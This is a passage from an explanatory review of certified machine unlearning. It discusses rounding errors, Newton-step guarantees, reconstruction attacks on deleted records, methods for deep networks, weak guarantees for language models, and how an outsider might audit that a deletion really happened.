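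Rounding did more damage in ridge regression, which combines squared error with a penalty and for which deletion is exact in theory. A developer can store sums over the data and subtract each deleted record's contribution, but rounding errors build up in the stored sums. In a stress test with 32-bit numbers, Zhao and colleagues found that 1,703 of 9,000 updated models differed from the retrained weights by more than the permitted 0.1%. One check tested whether each model solved the stored equations. All 1,703 passed because the equations themselves contained the rounding errors. A second check, which allowed for these errors, passed none of the 1,703, but at first it also failed to certify about a third of the acceptable models. With 64-bit numbers, all 9,000 models were within the limit and passed.

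### Many parameters and long sequences

In *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) studied models with about as many weights as records. Their method adds noise directly to the updated weights, in proportion to the largest likely distance between these and the retrained weights. With so many weights, the combined noise can ruin the predictions unless that distance shrinks faster than 1/√n as the number of records, n, grows. After one Newton step, the distance shrinks at roughly 1/√n, which is too slow even for a single deleted record. After two steps, it shrinks at roughly 1/n, which is fast enough for any fixed number of deleted records.

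The case against a single step rests partly on simulations, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error. Two steps still take less computation than retraining by Newton's method, which took between 4 and 20 steps in Zou and colleagues' experiments. They also point out that the original paper's pseudo-code appears to leave the penalty out of the Hessian, so a developer who copied it literally would not take the Newton step that the proof covers.

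In practice, each deletion usually starts from a model that already contains errors from earlier ones. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, analyse sequences that delete up to a fixed share of the data. The number of Newton steps needed per deletion depends on what the guarantee covers and on whether the developer may keep an unpublished copy of the model without the added noise:

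| What the developer keeps | Guarantee for each released model separately | Guarantee for the whole sequence of releases |
|---|---|---|
| An unpublished model without noise | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Only the published, noisy model | 2 steps | 3 steps |

One step can be enough here because Shang and colleagues use Gaussian noise, whose total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. The total length of the Laplace noise in the 2025 paper grows in proportion to the number of weights, but Laplace noise gives a guarantee without δ.

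The step counts hold with high probability for large datasets, under assumptions that include inputs following a bell curve. In one test with 300 weights and 1,200 records, 14 of 3,000 deletions needed extra optimisation after three steps. The analysis also assumes that deletion requests do not depend on earlier releases, the same assumption that is a problem for quantized k-means.

### Comparing the models from before and after

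Someone with both models can often recover what the developer deleted. In the example with 1, 2 and 6, the mean was 3 before the deletion and 1.5 after it, so the deleted value is 3 × 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 6.

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) extends this to models with many weights. The attacker knows the weights before and after one deletion and has public data from similar people, but none of the training data. The attacker reverses the Newton update by multiplying the change in the weights by the Hessian, which is estimated from the public data. This gives an estimate of the deleted record's gradient, which in linear regression is a multiple of the record's input. Such models usually include a constant 1 in every input, which lets the attacker work out the scale.

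On census income data from three US states, the attack reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly from linear regressions. It was less exact for logistic regression, though still better than guesses based on public data, and it recovered recognisable images from classifiers built on fixed random features. But when Bertran and colleagues ran a leading membership inference attack on only a single linear model, it did little better than chance. Asking for deletion can therefore expose a person whose data was fairly safe in the original model.

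The attack doesn't contradict the certified removal theorem, because the definition compares only the later model with a retrained one and doesn't cover attackers who kept the earlier model. The attack also doesn't depend on any error in the Newton update, since Bertran and colleagues retrained fully after each deletion. But this means certified removal doesn't protect someone from the attack if their data went into a model with published weights. Shang and colleagues define a guarantee for the whole sequence of releases, but it doesn't provide this protection either, because the sequence starts after the first deletion and leaves out the original model.

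Loss perturbation does not stop the attack, because the Newton update keeps the original noise b, which cancels when the attacker compares the two models. Retraining with new noise would give better protection here. In the budget example, the deleted record contributes at most 2 to the gradient, while each component of the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which limits what an attacker can learn about the deleted record even from both models.

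## Do deletion guarantees extend to deep networks?

Guo and colleagues say their method does not support deep networks trained end to end, where training adjusts every layer of weights together. The losses of these networks are not convex, and the proof needs a loss with a single minimum and positive curvature in every direction.

The problem appears even in a network with just two weights, u and v, that predicts their product uv, where the target is 1 and the loss is ½(uv − 1)².

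- Every pair with uv = 1 has zero loss, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1). The pair that training reaches depends on the starting weights.
- At (1, 1), all four entries of the Hessian are 1. This matrix has no inverse, so the Newton update does not exist.
- At (0, 0), the gradient is zero although the loss is not at its minimum. A gradient residual of zero therefore no longer proves that an update has reached the retrained optimum.

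A small penalty on the weights makes the Hessian invertible at the minima, but two minima remain, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. If the deleted record influenced which minimum the original training run reached, a Newton update would stay near that minimum and preserve the influence. Guo and colleagues suggest that a proof for deep networks might have to show that deletion does not move the model out of its local optimum.

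The size of the Hessian is a further obstacle. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, has about 11.2 million weights, so its full Hessian would have about 125 trillion entries and take up 500 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

### Removing data from the last layer only

Guo and colleagues' first workaround applies the Newton update only to the network's last layer, which is often a linear classifier. The earlier layers act as a feature extractor, which turns raw input into a list of numbers. They don't need the update if the developer trained them on other data.

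They tested this on LSUN, a dataset of scene photographs, using a million images in ten categories. With ε = 1, the classifier allowed over 10,000 removals before retraining, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, a substantial loss that meant nearly 50% more errors. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds to train the last layer. On SST, a set of film reviews, the extractor was a pretrained language model. Each removal took 0.07 seconds, and training the last layer took 61.5 seconds.

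The LSUN extractor was trained on a billion Instagram images, and the certificate does not cover their owners. Guo and colleagues treat this data as public and therefore not subject to removal. If an owner requested deletion, the developer would have to retrain the extractor.

The second workaround is for extractors that also learn from the private data. The developer trains the extractor with differential privacy and leaves it unchanged after a deletion. The ε and δ of the overall guarantee are then the sums of those for the extractor and the last layer.

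"Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models" compares a differentially private feature extractor, combined with a last layer that supports certified removal, against a fully differentially private network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Both had to support ten removals. At a total ε of about 0.1, the combined method classified 71.2% of digits correctly and the fully private network 22.7%. The last layer needs much less noise than private training would add, and it can partly correct for the extractor's noisy features. A removal took 0.27 seconds, while retraining the small network took more than an hour and a half.

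### Separate networks for separate data

Exact deletion is possible for deep networks if no single network learns from all the data. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning* (Dine and Furon, 2026) summarises SISA, a method of this kind that Bourtoule and others published in 2021. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate network on each and combines their predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the network that learned from it, starting from a checkpoint saved before that record entered training. SISA applies the modularity of divide-and-conquer k-means to deep learning.

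The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. With 20 shards of equal size, one request affects 5% of the data, but ten requests in random shards affect eight of the 20 networks on average. Each network also learns from only 5% of the data, which can make it less accurate. The developer also has to store all the networks and their checkpoints. Dine and Furon consider the trade-off between storage and accuracy the main limitation at scale, especially when the data to be deleted spans several shards.

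### Certifying a whole network

Zhang and others kept the Newton step in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They confined the weights to a limited region, included a penalty to make the curvature positive, and added Gaussian noise to the updated weights. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues object in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) that this method requires a smooth loss, a unique best model and knowledge of the smallest curvature at that model.

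The noise is also a problem in large networks. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) restates the rule from Zhang's paper. If the updated and retrained weights are at most a distance r apart, the noise on each weight needs a standard deviation of at least r√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is about 4.8r. Over the 11.2 million weights of ResNet-18, the noise vector would have a length of about 16,000r.

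Koloskova and colleagues instead spread the noise over many training steps. Their method, noisy fine-tuning, requires no assumptions about the loss:

1. Shrink the list of weights, if necessary, to a length of at most C₀.
2. Compute the gradient on the retained data and shrink it to a length of at most C₁.
3. Take a training step of size η and add Gaussian noise to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then train normally on the retained data.

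To see why this works, suppose the same procedure is run on a model that never saw the deleted records. After step 1, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. Each training step can widen the gap by at most 2ηC₁, whatever the loss function, and the noise added at each step masks part of the gap until all of it is masked. By the paper's simplified formulas, the steps together add about 4.5 times as much noise variance as adding noise once would. But each step adds only a little, and training can repair some of the damage between steps. The normal training at the end cannot weaken the guarantee because it uses only retained data.

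This guarantee compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy treatment, whereas Guo's compares it with one fresh from retraining. An observer might be able to tell that the developer used the method, but could learn little about whether the deleted records were ever in the training data. Neither definition requires the model to perform well. Mu and Klabjan (2024) point out in *Rewind-to-Delete* that a developer could satisfy certified removal by drawing the weights at random both before and after deletion.

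In their own method, the developer saves a checkpoint partway through training and reloads it when a deletion request arrives, then repeats the remaining steps on the retained data and adds noise once at the end. Training with and without the deleted records starts from the same weights, and a few records out of many change each gradient only slightly, so the two runs are still close at an early checkpoint. Using an earlier checkpoint reduces the noise needed but takes more computation. Going back to the start is the same as retraining and needs no noise. The proof assumes a smooth loss, bounded gradients, and training steps of constant size that each use the whole dataset.

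In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) modify noisy fine-tuning by splitting the weights into blocks and adding noise to one block at a time while freezing the others. Each weight still receives the same amount of noise per step, but each step disturbs less of the network.

They also replace the worst-case starting gap, 2C₀, with an estimate of the real distance between the original and retrained models. The estimate comes from ten pairs of training runs, one run in each pair with all the data and the other with some of it removed. The certificate holds only if the estimate is at least as large as the real distance, and the extra runs are worthwhile only if the developer can reuse the estimate for many similar deletions.

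### Small networks or weak guarantees

In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training data. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other.

| Method | Largest networks tested | ε | Accuracy | Cost against retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning (Koloskova and colleagues) | 20,000 weights | 1 | 50%, the target for both | 23 epochs against 30 |
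| Rewinding (Mu and Klabjan) | ResNet-18 | Very high | AUC 0.956 against 0.984 | 0.91 hours against 4.57 |
| One block at a time (Dolgova and Stich) | ViT-Tiny, pretrained | 30 | About 89% | Under 1.5 epochs against 50 |
| One block at a time (Dolgova and Stich) | ResNet-18 | 165,000 | 83.4% against 86.1% | 0.85 minutes against 46 |

Only the network with 20,000 weights has a strong guarantee, and it is a weak classifier. Koloskova and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and deleted a random 10% of the images. The noisy steps reduced its accuracy to almost zero before normal training restored it. Reaching 40% accuracy took 10 epochs instead of 18, but the number of epochs saved depended on the target accuracy.

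They also tried a ResNet-18 extractor trained on public images, with three new layers on top, and deleted data only from those layers. Accuracy was much higher, but the savings were smaller. Reaching 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 took about 10% less time than retraining, and reaching 60% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, took 32 epochs instead of 34. A differentially private version never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, even with ε = 50.

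When Dolgova and Stich applied ordinary noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further training steps. Adding noise one block at a time solved that problem, but at ε = 30 the definition lets the two probabilities differ by a factor of about ten trillion. At ε = 165,000, the certificate rules out nothing of practical interest. The true leakage may be far smaller than these bounds allow, and a membership inference test found no sign of the deleted class. However, that test covers only one attack, and a certificate was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary. As with LSUN, the ViT-Tiny certificate does not cover the pretraining images.

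Mu and Klabjan concede that in their experiments every certified method, including their own, gave reasonable accuracy only at very high ε. They also departed from the theorem by training on large batches instead of the full dataset, and they estimated the loss's smoothness and the gradient limit by sampling. Their deletions were more realistic than most, however. They trained ResNet-18 to classify celebrities' faces as male or female, then removed every photograph of certain people, about 2% of the data.

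In the same tests, Zhang's method took 0.32 hours to delete data from the face model and 0.58 hours to train it. On hospital records, with a much smaller network, deletion took 294 seconds and training 266, so retraining would have been faster. Another method, by Qiao and others, deleted faces almost instantly, but only because it computed corrections in advance, which extended training to more than four days.

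Dolgova and Stich offer a reason why worst-case certificates save so little time. Noisy fine-tuning takes a fixed number of steps, and its guarantee holds for any starting weights, so a developer could start from an untrained network and get almost as good a result. At ε = 1, if fine-tuning the trained network misses an accuracy target 1% of the time, fine-tuning an untrained one misses it at most about 2.7% of the time. The procedure would then be a fast way to train from scratch, and the original model would contribute very little.

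If this is right, the savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured at ε = 1 may come mostly from a slow retraining baseline rather than, as they suggest, from knowledge kept from the original model. Dolgova and Stich describe a tension rather than a strict impossibility. Their argument is weak when ε is large, and it does not apply to guarantees that depend on the starting point, such as the one for rewinding.

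### Language models and weaker guarantees

The tests of these whole-network methods used networks trained on images and hospital records, not large language models, which can have billions of weights. Koloskova and colleagues expect very large networks to be harder because the noise grows with the number of weights. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, also concludes that certificates for convex losses scale poorly to deep networks.

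Uncertified methods are easier to apply to language models, but they may change a model's output without removing what it has learned. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that the output stage can suppress an answer while the earlier layers still encode it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that many leading methods mainly misalign the last layer with the features it receives, and that those features still distinguish the supposedly forgotten data.

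Some recent guarantees concern a model's outputs rather than its training data. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) bounds how often an image generator still produces an unwanted concept. The bound combines a measured failure rate with margins for sampling and classifier error. It does not show that any person's pictures have stopped influencing the model.

Dine and Furon build two simple statistical models, one of all the data and one of the retained data, and use the difference between them to correct a classifier's predictions. They prove that, under certain conditions, this brings the predictions closer to those of an ideal retrained model. But the result holds only on average over inputs, so it gives no assurance about any individual record. A developer can also make the correction without changing the network, in which case the ICO's objection to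 output filters would apply.

### Can an outsider check that deletion took place?

A person who requests deletion usually sees neither the training process nor the weights, and even the weights might not show whether the developer deleted the data. For example, the mean of 1, 3 and 5 is 3, and it stays 3 after the developer deletes the 3, so the stored mean cannot show whether the deletion happened. Networks raise a similar concern, and Koloskova and colleagues cite work by Thudi and others on servers that might forge unlearning.

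Certified removal is even harder to verify by inspection, because it depends on how likely a procedure is to produce different models, and a single model cannot reveal those probabilities. An auditor would need evidence about the procedure, such as training records that someone can replay or a cryptographic proof that the developer ran the right code. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) notes that such approaches tie the developer to particular algorithms, records or infrastructure.

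Most deletion checks that work on ordinary services use only a model's predictions, which the developer controls. Zhou and colleagues built fake deletions that changed the predictions but left the internal representations intact. Three standard checks accepted about 97% of them.

Tests on outputs can also raise false alarms. In Mu and Klabjan's face experiment, an attack that compared predictions before and after deletion distinguished deleted people from strangers with an AUC of 0.81, even when the developer had retrained from scratch. They attribute such results partly to differences between the two groups.

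Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the two models' internal activations, the numbers passed between layers. Their test checks for changes concentrated on the deleted records, using similar retained records as a control. It rejected more than 99% of the fake updates. It accepted 98.9% of real updates that removed a whole class and 94.9% of those that removed a random 10% of the data.

These "real" updates included four approximate methods, so passing the test shows that an update affected the requested records, but not that it reduced their influence as much as retraining would. The test also accepted 84% of class deletions and 65% of random ones when the developer removed only three-quarters of the requested records.

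The auditor needs access to both models, running on a system that reports their activations accurately. The auditor also needs the deleted records, so someone has to keep the data and the old model until the audit is over.
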